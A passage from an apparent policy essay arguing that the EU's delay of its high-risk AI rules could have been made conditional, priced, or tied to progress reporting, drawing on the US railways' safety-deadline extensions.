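The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules resembles the three free years that Congress gave the railways. Every seller gets the later date, even those that have done nothing. The EU could have made the delay conditional on work that doesn't depend on the missing standards. For example, a company selling hiring software might have kept the new date of December 2027 only if it had documented its training data and built a log of the system's decisions by August 2026.

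Conditions like these work best when the firm controls the result. A railway could train its drivers, but it couldn't force the owner of a radio frequency to sell. An AI developer shouldn't lose an extension because a standards committee is late or no qualified auditor is available. The regulator also needs enough staff. Railway safety plans ran to about 5,000 pages each, and Fleming reported fears that extension requests would overwhelm the officials reviewing them.

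Progress towards a safety test that nobody has invented is also harder to check than the railways' progress was. Officials could count the locomotives with the right equipment, and they knew what the finished system had to do. An AI regulator could mostly check effort, for example by asking developers to publish the tests they have tried, including the failures. A required benchmark score would be easier to check, but developers would probably concentrate on the benchmark, much as the passenger railways concentrated on the criteria for extending their deadline.

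A legislature that can't define useful milestones could charge for the extra time. In the first example, the firm waited because a 40% chance of postponement reduced its expected cost of waiting to $9 million. If the firm had to pay $3 million to use the postponement, that expected cost would rise to $10.2 million and preparing would be cheaper.

Whatever conditions are attached to a postponement, the regulator needs to know well before the new deadline how much progress firms have made. It can ask them, but a firm that wants another postponement has a reason to say it isn't ready. After 2015 American railways had to report every quarter how much equipment they had installed and tested, and by June 2018 the regulator had identified 12 that were at risk of missing both the deadline and the extension. The EU could ask sellers of high-risk AI for similar reports during 2027. Lawmakers could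 then tell whether firms were held up by missing standards or had not started.
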